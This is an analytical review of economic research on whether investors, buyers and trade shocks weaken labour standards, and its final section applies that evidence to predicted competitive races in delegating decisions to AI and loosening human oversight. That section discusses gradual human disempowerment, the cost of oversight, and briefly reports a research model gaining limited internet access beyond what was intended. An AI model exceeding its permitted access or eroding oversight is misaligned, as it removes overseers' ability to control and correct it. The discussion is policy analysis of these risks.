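The difference may arise from how the rules impose costs. A dismissal rule makes it more expensive for a firm to cut staff, and the firm can read the notice period and severance pay in the statute before it invests. The right to form a union costs an employer nothing until workers use it, and the cost then depends on what they win. An investor may also expect to operate its own plant without a union, regardless of the law.

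Political freedom may also account for some of the benefit that Rodrik and Kucera found. Kamata (2020) found that countries with more political and civil freedom tended to receive more foreign investment, although the estimates were not always statistically significant.

The studies of dismissal rules and those of union rights may also disagree because they examine different countries, not because investors treat the two protections differently. The dismissal studies mostly follow rich countries, where employers generally have to obey the law, while most of the research on union rights includes many poor countries with weak enforcement. A convincing test would include both protections in one regression for the same countries.

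Even on dismissal rules, the evidence is mixed. Wood, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Foreign direct investment and employment rights in South-Eastern Europe*, studied countries including Greece, Romania, Serbia and Albania. They found that weakening important aspects of employment rights was associated with less foreign investment, and that stronger rights were more likely to attract it inside the European Union. They suggest that secure workers are more committed and that employers who cannot easily dismiss people choose and train them more carefully. But several of these governments deregulated during the financial crisis that began in 2008, some of them as a condition of emergency loans. Investors would have avoided Greece in 2012 whatever its labour laws, so the result is better evidence that deregulation failed to bring investors back than that it drove them away.

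### Buyers reward compliant factories

A buyer that orders goods from a factory but does not employ its workers knows the price, the delivery date and perhaps something about working conditions. If better conditions raise the price and the buyer does not care about them, factories that improve conditions should lose orders.

In *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018), Distelhorst and Locke tested whether buyers reward higher standards, using records from a sourcing agent, a company that finds suppliers for retailers and clothing brands. Most of the agent's customers are in North America and Western Europe. The agent audits factories against its own code of labour and environmental standards and grades them from A to D. Distelhorst and Locke count A and B as compliant, a level that only 21% of the factories reached in 2012.

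Compliant factories received 64% more business that year, averaging $4.1 million in orders against $2.5 million for non-compliant factories. Much of this gap arose because compliant factories were also larger, delivered on time more often and passed more quality inspections. Adjusting for such differences cuts the gap from $1.6 million to about $0.9 million. Some of the remaining gap may reflect good management, which could make factories better at both making goods and passing audits.

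The main test therefore compares each factory with itself over time, using data on 2,447 factories in 36 countries from 2009 to 2012, with factory and year effects. When a factory became compliant, its annual orders rose by about $110,000, or 4% of average order value, with a plausible range of 1% to 7%. Controlling for delivery and quality hardly changed the estimate. Buyers seem to have given factories a larger reward for improving than penalty for slipping.

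The 4% figure probably understates what compliance meant to a typical factory. The regression uses logarithms, and its coefficient of 0.143 corresponds to an increase of about 15%. The 4% seems to be lower because Distelhorst and Locke convert the effect into dollars and divide by the mean order value, which a few very large factories pull up. However, when they allowed each factory its own time trend, the coefficient was similar (0.126) but no longer distinguishable from zero, which makes the effect less certain.

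The results by industry, converted in the same way as the 15%, are:

| Industry | Change in orders on becoming compliant | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | +21% | +7% to +36% |
| Toys | +7% | −13% to +31% |
| Cookware | +3% | −17% to +29% |
| Furniture and home decor | −1% | −20% to +22% |
| Other products | +6% | −40% to +89% |

Only the effect for clothing is statistically significant. Distelhorst and Locke connect this to three decades of campaigns against sweatshops, which have targeted clothing brands far more than sellers of cookware. This explanation is plausible and fits the California effect. But the ranges for the other industries are so wide that each includes 21%, so the data do not show that buyers of toys or furniture behave differently.

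The overall result could mean either that some factories can meet basic standards without becoming more expensive or that some buyers will pay extra. The records don't show which, because they give the total value of orders but not prices and quantities. The difference matters a great deal to a factory owner. Suppose a factory sells $100 of goods and keeps $2 as profit. If orders grow by 4% at the same price, its profit rises by 8 cents. If the price rises by 4% instead, its profit triples to $6. Both figures leave out the cost of complying, which could easily exceed 8 cents.

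The agent's customers may also be unusual. A factory that improves might win orders from them but lose orders from buyers who only want low prices, and those losses would not appear in the data. Buyers also don't reward national respect for unions. By value, 78% of the orders went to countries in the worst quarter of the world for freedom of association. Factories can win orders by passing audits even when their government suppresses unions.

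### Conditions or paperwork?

An auditor spends a day or two in a factory, which is enough time to look for blocked exits, ask for payroll records and talk to some workers. It is much harder to learn whether those records are genuine or whether the manager would dismiss someone for organising a union. Distelhorst and Locke accept that audits show conditions at only one point in time, depend on the auditor's training and are poor at detecting violations of rights such as freedom of association. They assume only that factories with better grades comply better on average.

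An inspector who checks working hours may not learn about structural dangers that the factory owner knows about. In 2013, 1,129 garment workers died in the Rana Plaza disaster in Bangladesh. Mosley writes that the factory owners had known about the buildings' structural weaknesses.

Buyers see a factory's grade rather than its actual conditions, so the grade is the right measure of what they respond to. For workers, though, any gap between grades and conditions matters a lot. If a factory can move from C to B by improving its record-keeping, buyers are rewarding paperwork, and the incentive to improve real conditions is weaker than the incentive to look compliant. Distelhorst and Locke found a smaller effect for factories that had worked with the agent for longer, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, experienced buyers may trust a changed grade less than what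 they already knew.

The main test also compares grades and orders in the same year, which leaves doubt about which caused which. A factory that expects a large order from a cautious brand may improve conditions before the audit, so the expected order would have caused the compliance. Buyers would still be creating pressure to comply, but a factory that improved on its own initiative would not necessarily find new customers.

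### What Vietnamese firms would spend

In *Chains of Love?* (2018), Edmund Malesky and Mosley ran a survey experiment with factory managers in Vietnam. The firms had about 125 workers on average, and investors from elsewhere in Asia owned most of them. Managers imagined that they could join a multinational's supply chain if they complied with its labour code, and said how much they would spend on compliance. One version of the question described the new market as European and another as Indian.

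On average, the firms would spend 6.5% of their operating costs, and significantly more for access to Europe than to India. Mosley attributes the difference to managers expecting higher earnings in rich markets. This supports the idea that it matters whom a country sells to, and it shows a firm-level incentive that the cross-country studies could only infer.

Spending 6.5% is a lot for a business with thin margins. A factory with costs of $98 for every $100 of sales would have to spend over $6 more, about three times its profit. Extra orders at the old price could not cover that if the cost applied to everything the factory made. Managers who meant their answers must have expected European buyers to pay higher prices, or hoped to gain in some other way, such as by learning to make more valuable goods. But managers did not have to act on their hypothetical answers, and some may have wanted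 to sound responsible.

The firms' interest also depended on which market seemed open. In a similar survey in 2016, they were willing to pay more for labour improvements to gain access to the American market than to the Chinese one. By 2017, after the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, many had turned their attention to China.

### Twelve cents on a shirt

The saving from weak standards shrinks once labour is only part of a product's cost:

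change in price = labour's share of the price × change in labour cost

Suppose a shirt sells for $30 in a shop, the importer pays the factory $6 for it, and factory labour makes up 20% of that $6, or $1.20. If protections such as safer equipment and paid leave raise labour costs by 10%, they add 12 cents to the cost of the shirt, which is 2% of the import price and 0.4% of the shop price. A 10% tariff on the import price would add 60 cents. A late delivery that loses the importer a week of sales might cost it far more than 12 cents a shirt.

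Estimates for real factories are similar. Distelhorst and Locke cite a 2014 report by the Fair Wear Foundation, which works to improve conditions in clothing factories. The foundation estimated that paying a living wage in China and Vietnam would require raising sewing wages by between 10% and 102%, but would raise the prices importers pay by only 2% to 12%.

The cost can still matter a great deal to the factory. If the factory earns a profit of 2%, it makes 12 cents on each shirt, exactly what the new protections would cost. If it cannot raise its price, it loses its entire profit. A sum that a shopper would never notice can therefore decide whether the factory's owner supports a labour law or fights it. The 12 cents also matter more when a buyer is choosing between two otherwise equal factories, which is the situation that people who warn of a race to the bottom have in mind. When the factories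 differ in speed, quality or tariffs, weak standards will seldom decide which one gets the order.

### Acting on what investors are thought to want

Governments hear about how investors and buyers respond to labour standards mainly from people with a stake in the matter. A factory owner who stands to lose 12 cents a shirt will complain to the ministry, but an importer that chose the country for its port has no reason to tell the ministry that it never looked at the labour code.

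The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports reinforced the message by marking countries down for extensive employment regulation. According to Wood and colleagues, the International Monetary Fund relied on those reports in 2006 when it called Romania's labour market "overly rigid" and pressed the country to deregulate further, although Romania had made reforms since the indicators came out. In 2013 a commission appointed by the World Bank's president called the index a poor guide for policymakers, partly because it mainly measured the law on paper.

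Governments in rich countries can hold the same belief. Early in 2017, British ministers hinted that the United Kingdom might turn to low taxes and light regulation after leaving the European Union. The foreword to Andriescu and Giles's report describes this as an implicit threat to the rest of Europe. Andriescu and Giles reviewed the research and concluded that different kinds of investment go to places with different standards. They also concluded that countries would probably compete for skilled work by offering good conditions and, at the same time, for cheap work by offering poor ones.

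There is some evidence, at least in rich countries, that loosening dismissal rules attracts export factories, but almost none that restricting unions does. Ministers may still restrict unions, because journalists report plant closures like Hoover's in Dijon but not the investors who never considered leaving.

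## Trade shocks and working conditions inside countries

Foreign trade can change working conditions even when labour law stays the same. A factory that loses orders may put off replacing a worn machine guard, and a factory with more orders may add a night shift. Economists measure such effects by comparing workers in the same country who faced different amounts of the same trade shock.

### How one tariff change hits regions differently

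A tariff cut affects some industries far more than others, and regions specialise in different industries. Suppose that foreign governments cut their tariffs on a country's clothing by 10 percentage points and on its furniture by 2:

| | Jobs in clothing | Jobs in furniture | Exposure to the tariff cuts | Rise in share of temporary contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region A** | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 5 points |
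| **Region B** | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 2 points |

Region A had 4.8 points more exposure, and its share of temporary contracts rose by 3 points more, so the estimated effect is about 0.6 points per point of exposure. Economists call this a shift-share design. If the national government relaxed its rules on temporary work in the same years, the share would probably rise by about the same amount in both regions, and the difference between them would not change. The comparison also removes the effects of recessions and changes in reporting, as long as they affect both regions equally.

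*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) used a version of this design to study how Chinese imports affected local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Because a slump in an American industry could draw in imports, the paper used Chinese sales to other rich countries as an instrument. Rising imports increased unemployment and reduced wages in the places that made competing goods. Later researchers adapted the method to study injuries and unions.

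However, the design measures only differences between regions. If the tariff cuts had raised temporary contracts by a further 2 points in every region, the estimate in the example would be the same.

### Temporary contracts and night shifts in Eastern Europe

When Eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007, they adopted its trade policy, which older members had designed without regard to factories in Hungary or Latvia. They gained better access to foreign markets through the EU's existing trade agreements. The Czech Republic, for example, went from 30 trade agreements in 2002 to 65 in 2008. Most of the new members also had to lower their own tariffs.

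In *Trade Liberalization and Working Conditions*, Alvarez, Orefice and Toubal (2025) compared 4.3 million workers in 15 regions of nine countries before enlargement and in 2014. They built separate indices of export and import liberalisation, each running from 0 for the least affected region to 1 for the most affected. The data on contracts, schedules and pay came from employer surveys, which left out firms with fewer than ten workers.

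| Effect of a rise of 0.1 in the index | Better export access | Lower import tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a temporary contract | +1.2 points | No clear effect |
| Chance of shift, night or weekend work | +1.5 points | No clear effect |
| Chance of overtime | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Hours worked | About +1% (weakly significant) | No clear effect |
| Wages | No clear effect | About −7% |

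Workers in the regions with the largest gains in export access were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have a temporary contract than those in the regions with the smallest. This is a big difference, since only about 9.5% of workers had such contracts in 2014. The effect was more than twice as large for production and service workers as for managers. It also appeared in the service sector, perhaps because exporters and their employees spent more at local businesses.

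Alvarez and colleagues explain that a firm with new foreign orders cannot be sure they will last, so it hires people it can easily dismiss. Workers did not seem to receive higher pay in return, and Alvarez and colleagues suggest that high unemployment let firms expand without raising wages. But the estimate is imprecise, and a 0.1 rise in the export index could have changed wages by anywhere from about -0.5% to almost +5%. The wage comparison also holds hours fixed, so people who worked longer may still have taken home more. In manufacturing, permanent workers' pay rose by about 3.5%, while temporary workers worked longer hours without a clear increase in pay.

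A temporary job is worse than a permanent one but may be better than none. Groups with high unemployment in 2002 tended to have more temporary contracts in 2014, so some temporary jobs may have gone to people who would otherwise have been out of work.

Much of the study's comparison is also between countries rather than between regions under the same national laws, because six of the nine countries count as a single region each. The share of workers on temporary contracts rose in four countries, including the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and fell in the other five. If the Czech and Slovak governments had loosened their rules on temporary work for unrelated reasons, the resulting rise could appear in the estimates as an effect of exports. Controls for unemployment, prices, migration and foreign capital do not rule this out. With only 15 regions, the margins of error are also less reliable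 than one might expect from a sample of 4.3 million. Hungary's "before" survey dates from 2006, two years after the country joined the EU.

### Fire alarms in Myanmar

Myanmar offers a cleaner comparison, because all the factories were in one country. In the mid-2000s it exported almost no manufactured goods, partly because of American and European sanctions. Japan had no sanctions, and woven clothes such as shirts could enter duty-free even if they were made from cheap Chinese fabric. Knitted clothes such as T-shirts qualified only if the fabric was made in Myanmar, which had hardly any textile industry. When Japanese buyers turned to Southeast Asia in the late 2000s, factories that already made woven clothes had an early advantage.

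Tanaka (2017), in *Exporting Sweatshops*, used this accident of customs law as an instrument. The main sample was 143 locally owned plants that had opened before 2005, which Tanaka's team surveyed between 2013 and 2015. Plants that made woven clothes in 2005 were 27 percentage points more likely to export later, though in 2005 they did not differ systematically from the others in size, wages or productivity.

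Tanaka scored each plant from 0 to 1 on fire safety, health care and workers' opportunities to negotiate with managers. Moving from no exports to exporting everything raised the average of the three scores by 0.27, compared with a mean of 0.21. The increase was about as large as the gap between local and foreign-owned plants in Myanmar. In the draft, wages also rose by about 15%, a weakly significant result, and excessive working hours did not clearly change. According to PEDL, a research programme on firms in poor countries that helped fund the work, the wage effect was not significant in Tanaka's 2020 published article.

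Simply comparing Myanmar before and after 2011 would have been misleading, because the government began democratic reforms that year and freed political prisoners. Those reforms applied to makers of both shirts and T-shirts.

Exporting made an audit by foreign buyers much more likely, but in Tanaka's breakdown, these audits account for only 20% of the gap in working conditions between exporters and other plants. Better management accounts for 12% and plant size for 51%. A fire alarm costs about the same whether it protects 100 people or 500, so it is cheaper per worker in a large plant. These shares describe how exporters differ from other plants and do not prove what caused the better conditions.

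The scores also measure equipment and procedures more than what happens to workers. A plant scores well for keeping a record of injuries, regardless of how many it records, and a suggestion box counts towards the negotiation score. Managers supplied the answers, but Tanaka's team toured most of the plants in 2013 and what they saw broadly matched.

### Injuries in American factories

Import competition puts a different kind of pressure on factories. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) starts from the fact that many costs of an accident arrive later, as higher insurance premiums, lawsuits or a bad reputation, and a firm that has closed by then does not pay them.

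Suppose a safety guard costs $10,000, and without it there is a 25% chance of an accident that would cost the firm $50,000 over the following years. The expected cost of an accident is $12,500, so a firm that is sure to survive buys the guard. If the firm has a 40% chance of closing before the bills arrive, its expected cost drops to $7,500 and it saves money by going without the guard, although the danger to the worker is the same. Translational Research Center's *Import penetration and workplace safety* (2025) describes a simpler explanation by Mao and colleagues, in which imports squeeze profits and firms cut back on costly compliance with safety rules.

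McManus and Schaur tested their prediction on injury records from about 172,000 American manufacturing plants between 1996 and 2007. They compared changes within each plant as Chinese imports grew faster or slower in its industry, using Chinese sales to other rich countries as the instrument. Over five years, Chinese imports in a typical industry more than tripled. This increase raised injury rates about 13% above what they would otherwise have been at the smallest tenth of plants, and 10% at the median plant. Plants with more than about 250 workers showed no significant effect, which fits the theory if large plants are less likely to close.

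They also examined a change in tariff policy. Until 2001 Congress voted every year on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low. It then made the low rates permanent, which removed the risk of a sudden increase without changing the tariffs. Injury rates at small plants rose more in industries where the possible increase had been larger. For an average industry, the effect on the smallest plants was about 6% over five years. The effect on the median plant was not significant.

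Injury rates in American manufacturing were falling throughout this period, so imports seem to have slowed the decline. McManus and Schaur (2016) roughly calculate that imports caused 62,000 to 90,000 extra injuries and illnesses a year between 2001 and 2007, or about 7% of all cases in manufacturing. They estimate that the harm at the smallest plants was equivalent to a wage cut of 1% to 2%.

Employers reported the injuries themselves, which might bias the results. But workers who fear losing their jobs tend to hide injuries, so underreporting would probably make the harm from imports look smaller than it was. The five-year comparison also leaves out plants that failed during that period, which is where the theory predicts the worst neglect.

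### Do exports make work safer?

Winning orders might make factories safer if losing them makes factories more dangerous. *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers* (Li and Liang 2022) used the same American injury survey, extended to 2011, and an instrument based on trade liberalisation in 19 other countries, such as India and Vietnam. An extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced the injury rate at local factories by 0.7%. Li and Liang estimate that American export growth over the period prevented about 55,000 injuries a year.

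Firms in exporting industries invested more in equipment, and where exports grew, workers made fewer complaints to safety inspectors. The improvement was larger in factories that were already fairly safe, so the safety gap between factories widened.

However, people in the same areas reported worse physical and mental health as exports grew. They also exercised less and were more likely to be obese. Li and Liang suspect that work had become more intense, although average hours hardly changed. These health data come from a telephone survey of all residents aged 18 to 65, most of whom did not work in factories, so the link to exports is less direct than it is for injuries.

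In Denmark, Hummels, Munch and Xiang found that rising exports led to more injuries, stress and heart disease. Li and Liang think the Danish and American studies disagree partly because the Danish study looked at stress and at hospital treatment for work injuries, while the American data cover every injury that employers had to record. A new machine with a proper guard might prevent cuts and crushed fingers, while a faster production line leaves its operators exhausted.

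### Longer hours in China

Trade can also affect workers by making parts and materials cheaper. After China joined the WTO in 2001, it cut tariffs mainly on the inputs its factories used. Fan, Lin and Lin (2020), in *The Hidden Cost of Trade Liberalization*, found that manufacturing workers became ill or injured more often in the prefectures where the cost of these inputs fell most. According to the National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Research progress on the relation between international trade and worker health* (2020), a cut of one standard deviation in input tariffs raised the probability that a worker had been ill or injured in the previous four weeks by 7.6 percentage points.

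In Fan and colleagues' model, cheaper materials make each hour of work more profitable, so firms offer more pay for longer hours. Unskilled workers respond more strongly to the offer, so their hours rise more and their hourly pay rises less. In the data, unskilled workers' hours also rose more, and their health suffered more. Fan and colleagues estimate that ignoring health would understate the widening gap in well-being between more and less educated workers by about 17%.

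The study controlled for local air quality and for other changes that came with WTO membership, such as the end of export quotas, and found no sign that the trend began before the tariff cuts. Workers reported their own health, so some of the increase in symptoms could reflect workers becoming more willing to mention a cough or a sore back.

These workers' firms were not failing, and many of the workers were probably earning more than before. Some would have chosen the extra hours even if they had known the risks. Fan and colleagues argue that workers considered the loss of free time but overlooked the damage to their health. They recommend safety requirements and limits on daily hours, protections they describe as weak in China.

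### Fewer union elections, more union members

Ahlquist and Downey (2023), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization*, found that import competition from China modestly reduced the share of American manufacturing workers in unions. Unionised factories tended to make higher-quality goods, which competed less directly with Chinese ones. Factories in "right-to-work" states, where workers can refuse to pay dues to the union that represents them, faced more direct competition, and fewer of their workers were in unions to begin with.

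Outside manufacturing, union membership increased. Less educated women moved from jobs in shops to jobs in hospitals and schools, where unions are stronger. An earlier draft, *Import Exposure and Unionization in the United States* (2019), describes these women as spouses and children of workers affected by imports. Ahlquist and Downey calculate that Chinese imports prevented 26% of the decline in union membership that would otherwise have occurred.

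Kutam and Roth, in *A Comment on "The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization"*, reproduced the original paper's main results. When they measured proportional changes, imports explained more of the decline in unionization within manufacturing between 1990 and 2014.

*Trade Competition and the Decline in Union Organizing* examines the elections in which American workers vote on whether to have a union. The number of these elections fell faster after 2000, and Chinese imports account for nearly all of that acceleration. Workers in factories that competed with imports could expect a union to win them less. For workers in other local workplaces, losing a job had become more serious because there were fewer jobs to move to.

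Both findings can be true, because elections measure attempts to organise new workplaces, while membership also depends on where people work. A woman who leaves a shop for a unionised hospital adds a member without an election. Her new job may well be better protected, but her move does not improve protection for the people still working in the shop.

None of this required a change in the right to organise, which most cross-country studies try to measure. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Ahlquist said that legal changes could still make it easier for unions to form and bargain, even with heavy trade with China.

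### Child labour in India

Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova applied the regional design to India's tariff cuts of the 1990s in *Trade Adjustment and Human Capital Investments* (2010). Child labour fell across rural India in that decade, but it fell less in districts whose industries lost more protection from imports. Poverty also fell less there, and they conclude that the cost of schooling kept some poor families from sending their children to school. In Vietnam, by contrast, research by Edmonds and Pavcnik, cited by Tanaka, found less child labour when liberalisation raised the prices of exported products. In both countries, child labour seems to have depended on whether trade raised or lowered family incomes.

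### Export growth and import competition

The results are easier to compare when they are grouped by the kind of shock:

| Shock | Where | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better access to export markets | Eastern Europe | Less overtime; higher pay for permanent manufacturing workers | More temporary contracts and irregular schedules |
| Better access to export markets | Myanmar | Fire safety, health care, negotiation | Nothing measured |
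| Export growth | United States | Fewer injuries | Self-reported health |
| Cheaper imported materials | China | Pay, in the model | Longer hours, more illness and injury |
| Import competition | Eastern Europe | Less overtime | Wages |
| Import competition | United States | Union membership outside manufacturing | Injuries at small and medium plants; union elections |
| Import competition | India | Nothing measured | Smaller decline in child labour |

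Growing exports seem to improve the protections a firm can buy, such as fire alarms and safer machines, because the firm has more money and more workers to spread the cost over. But export orders also make the firm want more work at awkward hours and more workers it can easily dismiss. Cheaper materials had a similar effect on working hours in China. Whether a study finds that exports improve or worsen conditions may therefore depend on whether it measures safety equipment or night work.

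Import competition looks worse for workers overall, although large American plants show no clear increase in injuries. Its effect on contracts is harder to predict, because firms that are losing sales hire fewer workers on any type of contract.

This pattern is tentative because no study measures equipment, schedules, injuries and illness for the same workers, and the places studied differ greatly. A factory in Yangon with no marked exits can improve cheaply, while a Danish factory has probably already made the easy improvements. Li and Liang also describe the wider research on import competition and workers' health as mixed.

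### Harm from trade is not a race between governments

These studies show that trade can worsen or improve working conditions without any government changing its rules. They test whether trade harms workers, not whether governments compete by lowering labour standards.

When an American plant neglected its machine guards because it expected to close, workers were injured, but not because federal safety law had been weakened to attract business. The studies could also miss a real race to the bottom. If a government relaxed its safety rules nationwide because a neighbour had relaxed its own, conditions might deteriorate equally in every region, and a comparison between regions would show nothing. Comparing regions under the same national laws makes the design convincing, but it also prevents the studies from detecting the effects of changes in those laws. The study of Eastern Europe is a partial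 exception, because it compares mostly across countries, but it cannot separate what firms did from what governments did.

Confusing the two can also lead researchers to misread the cross-country evidence, because scores for labour practices include violations by employers. If import competition leads struggling firms to dismiss union organisers, the national score falls, and a researcher may mistake this for a race to the bottom in enforcement even though inspectors are working as hard as before.

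A better test would examine whether the countries hit hardest by a trade shock then changed their labour laws or inspections, and whether their competitors did the same. Becher and Stegmueller (2025) trace part of the path from trade shock to policy in the United States. They found that import competition reduced union membership in congressional districts, and that weaker unions in turn affected how legislators acted on trade and on compensation for workers who lose from it. Trade can therefore change policy by weakening the people who defend workers' interests, even if no foreign government changes its labour laws. In the economic models, that would shift the reaction function without revealing its slope.

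The distinction also matters for what a government can do. If Chinese workers fell ill because firms lengthened the working day, an enforced limit on hours would help them, and China could adopt one without waiting for Vietnam to do the same. If the government had left hours unregulated for fear of losing orders to Vietnam, it would be reluctant to act alone. Fan and colleagues' data show that hours got longer, but not why the government allowed it.

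## What the labour evidence implies for predicted races in AI delegation

A government that is reluctant to limit working hours unless other countries do the same might be just as reluctant to act alone in requiring people to make decisions that AI systems could make faster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict a similar race in AI delegation, the transfer of tasks and decisions from people to AI systems. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people about investment, supply chains and resource use. Companies that kept strict human oversight would then fall behind those that gave up control, and might fail altogether. Governments would face similar pressure from foreign rivals in defence, economic planning and diplomacy.

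Laws could reserve critical decisions for people, but Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to evade such laws more as the cost of obeying them rises. A country that forgoes the economic gains of delegating to AI to protect its citizens' influence might also fall behind economically, and the most powerful economies would then be those where people have the least say.

Part of this prediction involves selection, where careful firms shrink and careless ones grow. Suppose two insurers each handle half of all claims. One has a person check every claim and the other has a person check one in ten, so people check 55% of claims overall. If the careful insurer's share of claims falls to 20%, people check only 28% overall, although neither insurer has changed its rules. A test of whether competitors copy each other would miss this decline.

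The labour studies do not cover AI, so applying their findings to AI delegation is an untested inference. They do suggest asking whether loosening human oversight brings a competitive gain, whether firms and governments believe that it does, and whether they loosen oversight as a result.

### Comparisons with labour and environmental rules

Kulveit and colleagues mention labour regulation mainly to contrast human workers with AI systems. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules, social contributions and income tax, while using AI systems involves few equivalent costs. By this reasoning, strong labour standards would make AI delegation more attractive. A government that wanted to keep people employed might then weaken those standards, though Kulveit and colleagues do not predict this.

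Critics of deregulation in the European Union draw a closer parallel. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* describes a protest by more than 120 civil society groups against the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. Critics warned that the changes, together with weaker social and environmental protections, could worsen working conditions and pollute air and water. The push for simpler rules followed the 2024 Draghi report, which warned that Europe was losing to the United States and China in innovation. This is evidence that concern about competitiveness influenced policy, but the package also covers data privacy, so it does not directly measure human control over AI.

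Other writers give reasons to doubt a simple race. Smuha (2021) argues in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’* that regulation could encourage people to adopt AI as well as reduce its risks. A country might therefore gain from stricter rules, much as a clothing factory can win orders by complying with a buyer's labour code. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress slowed, the advantage of delegating more decisions might stop growing before people lost much influence.

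### What human oversight costs

The gain from using AI is easy to confuse with the gain from removing human oversight. Suppose that an insurer spends $10 on each claim when a person decides it:

| How the insurer decides | Staff time | AI system | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | $6.00 | None | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| AI proposes and a person approves every claim | $2.00 | $0.50 | $4.00 | $6.50 |
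| AI decides and a person checks one claim in ten | $0.20 | $0.50 | $4.00 | $4.70 |

About two thirds of the total saving comes from using AI while a person still approves every claim. Dropping most of the checks saves another $1.80, or 28%, whereas better labour protections added only 2% to the import price of the shirt in the earlier example. These invented figures show how a race in AI delegation could be much stronger than one in labour standards.

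But mistakes can cancel the saving. If the AI system makes one mistake in 100 claims that a person would have caught, and each mistake costs the insurer $300, leaving 90% of claims unchecked costs an average of $2.70 per claim. At one mistake in 1,000, it costs 27 cents. The insurer therefore has more reason to drop the checks as its AI system becomes more reliable, or if customers bear the cost of the mistakes.

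OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's advanced models, one kind of oversight, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use. A rival with the same chips could run about 20% more work if it did no monitoring. But it might also miss a security breach, a risk the estimate doesn't include.

Leading developers find delegation itself worthwhile. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work. Humans supervised that work, so the figure does not show that the company gained by giving up control.

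Dismissal rules may be the labour standard most similar to human oversight, because both can slow a firm's response to changing conditions and both impose a direct cost. In rich countries, investors seem to prefer looser dismissal rules, so the evidence on these rules is less reassuring than the evidence on union rights. By the same reasoning, requiring human approval would disadvantage a trading firm, which has to react within seconds, more than a pension office.

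### Developers say they cannot slow down alone

The beliefs of AI developers are easier to study than those of labour ministries because the companies publish reasons for their decisions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competitive pressure makes it almost impossible to keep AI a "mere tool" without measures that nobody involved would like.

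A company also has an interest in saying that it cannot slow down alone, since this excuses its decision to continue, and it may want rules that hold back its rivals. Developers' statements are therefore good evidence that they consider competition a persuasive reason, but weaker evidence that it determines what they do.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed this commitment in February 2026.

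Anthropic gave competition as one reason for narrowing its safety pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

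Anthropic (2026) explained at greater length in its announcement that it could not clearly establish from its tests whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. On safeguards, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

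Technical difficulty alone does not explain the change, because Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing. Competition accounts for only part of the cost of pausing, since a company with no rivals would also lose revenue by delaying a product. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but "doesn't seem wrong". That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

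The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. This resembles regulatory chill. Unlike governments that keep a labour law but stop enforcing it, Anthropic changed the written commitment. It said that its existing safeguards had been affordable, and it added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. The change weakened a promise about future models, but it does not show that current safeguards got worse. A promise about training also does not determine how much authority users will give AI systems.

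Anthropic also reports a "race to the top", in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original 2023 policy. They may have been following Anthropic, but all three companies could also have been responding to the same public concern.

### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the clearest evidence that a developer can accept delays without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI acted after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It says the stronger security requirements brought "great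 cost and delays" to research.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the stronger controls that followed, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

These pauses count against the claim that competition always forces a company to keep going. Competition may still have had an effect, since OpenAI might have stopped for longer without rivals. The August step was also limited. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company did not pause all research, training or products.

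OpenAI had its own reasons to act, because a model that broke into other companies' systems could lead to lawsuits and drive away customers. Labour abuses often harm the employer less than they harm its workers. If AI failures mostly harm the company that causes them, that company has more reason to keep safeguards than a clothing factory has to protect its workers. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders.

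Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its own safeguards good enough to avoid the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Both companies had slowed some releases, but neither had stopped development. A few weeks of evidence from two companies is too little to tell whether AI companies strengthen their safeguards when rivals do.

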